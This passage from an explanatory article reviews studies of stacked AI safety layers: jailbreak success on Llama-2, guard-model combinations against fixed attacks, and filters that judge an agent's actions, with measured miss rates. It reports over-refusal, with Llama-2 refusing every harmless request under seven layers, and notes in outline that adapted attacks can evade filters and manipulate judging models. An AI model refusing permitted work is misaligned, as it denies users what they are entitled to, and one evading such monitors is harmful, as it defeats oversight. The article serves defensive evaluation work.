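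Strong layers are hard to study with this method because they leave too few failures to compare with another layer's. The same problem arises when the model itself refuses most attacks. On Llama-2, the search succeeded about 15% of the time without safeguards, and the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 depending on which two runs were compared. The first two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, which no pair of layers exceeded, so on their own they would have seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run showed that the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion.

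The share of the correlation that difficulty explained also fell on Llama-2, from 71% to 34%. Neither figure necessarily holds for stacked filters in general.

False refusals on Llama-2 were no more informative. Even without safeguards, the model refused half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. With all seven layers, it refused every harmless request in both sets.

The automated judge made mistakes too. One author read 618 of the answers, mostly ones on which the judge had been inconsistent or had given no verdict, and considered 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 according to the automated labels. Using the author's labels where available raised the attack's success rate by up to 6 points for individual layers and put every pair of layers without the guard model below the baseline correlation. The true success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones,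 but the main comparison between layers holds with either set of labels.

The paper is a preprint. Its authors have published their code and the results for each request, so other researchers can check the calculations.

### Stacks that face fixed attacks

Layers look more useful in studies where nobody adapts the attack to the defence. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against attacks chosen because they worked on unprotected models. Used on the model's answers, Llama Guard reduced successful attacks by an average of 67%, WildGuard by 71%, and the two together by 84%. The pair therefore let through 16% of the attacks that had worked before, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their misses were independent.

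The second guard model stopped a little under half of what the first had missed, with little further loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Unlike the four pairs in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this pair has two detectors that each work reasonably well.

Luo and Han also found far fewer false refusals, with their three recommended combinations wrongly refusing between 1.2% and 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts on two newer models. One of the three adds a safety reminder to the user's prompt, and it refused about as many harmless prompts as a similar combination without the reminder. So changing the prompt doesn't always cause a surge in refusals, though Luo and Han warn that defences at different stages may affect each other.

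In another encouraging result on fixed attacks, Xin, Chen and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. But a filter may stop detecting a technique once attackers adapt it to that filter. Other researchers have defeated whole pipelines of safeguards one stage at a time.

A third study, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), directly compares similar and dissimilar layers. It covers filters that check actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the filters should block.

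| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The pattern list and the language model missed almost exactly as many of the same actions as expected if they failed independently. The two language models missed nearly five times as many of the same actions as expected, which is consistent with earlier studies of language models as judges. A judge from another company shared about as many misses with the rest as judges from the same company shared with each other.

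Yang also found that a layer can improve without helping the stack. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern list's own miss rate by a fifth. But the language models had already caught almost all of the newly blocked actions, and no stack combining the pattern list with three of the models stopped any more actions than before.

The pattern list had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because its developers had tuned it on one and patched it after seeing failures in the other. On the third, which covered areas its patterns weren't written for, it missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. A layer that weak adds little even if its misses are independent of the other layers'. On a collection from another research team, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the misses of the pattern list and the language models were only about halfway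 between complete overlap and independence.

Nobody wrote these actions to get past the filter. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and can also word it to manipulate the language model that reads it.
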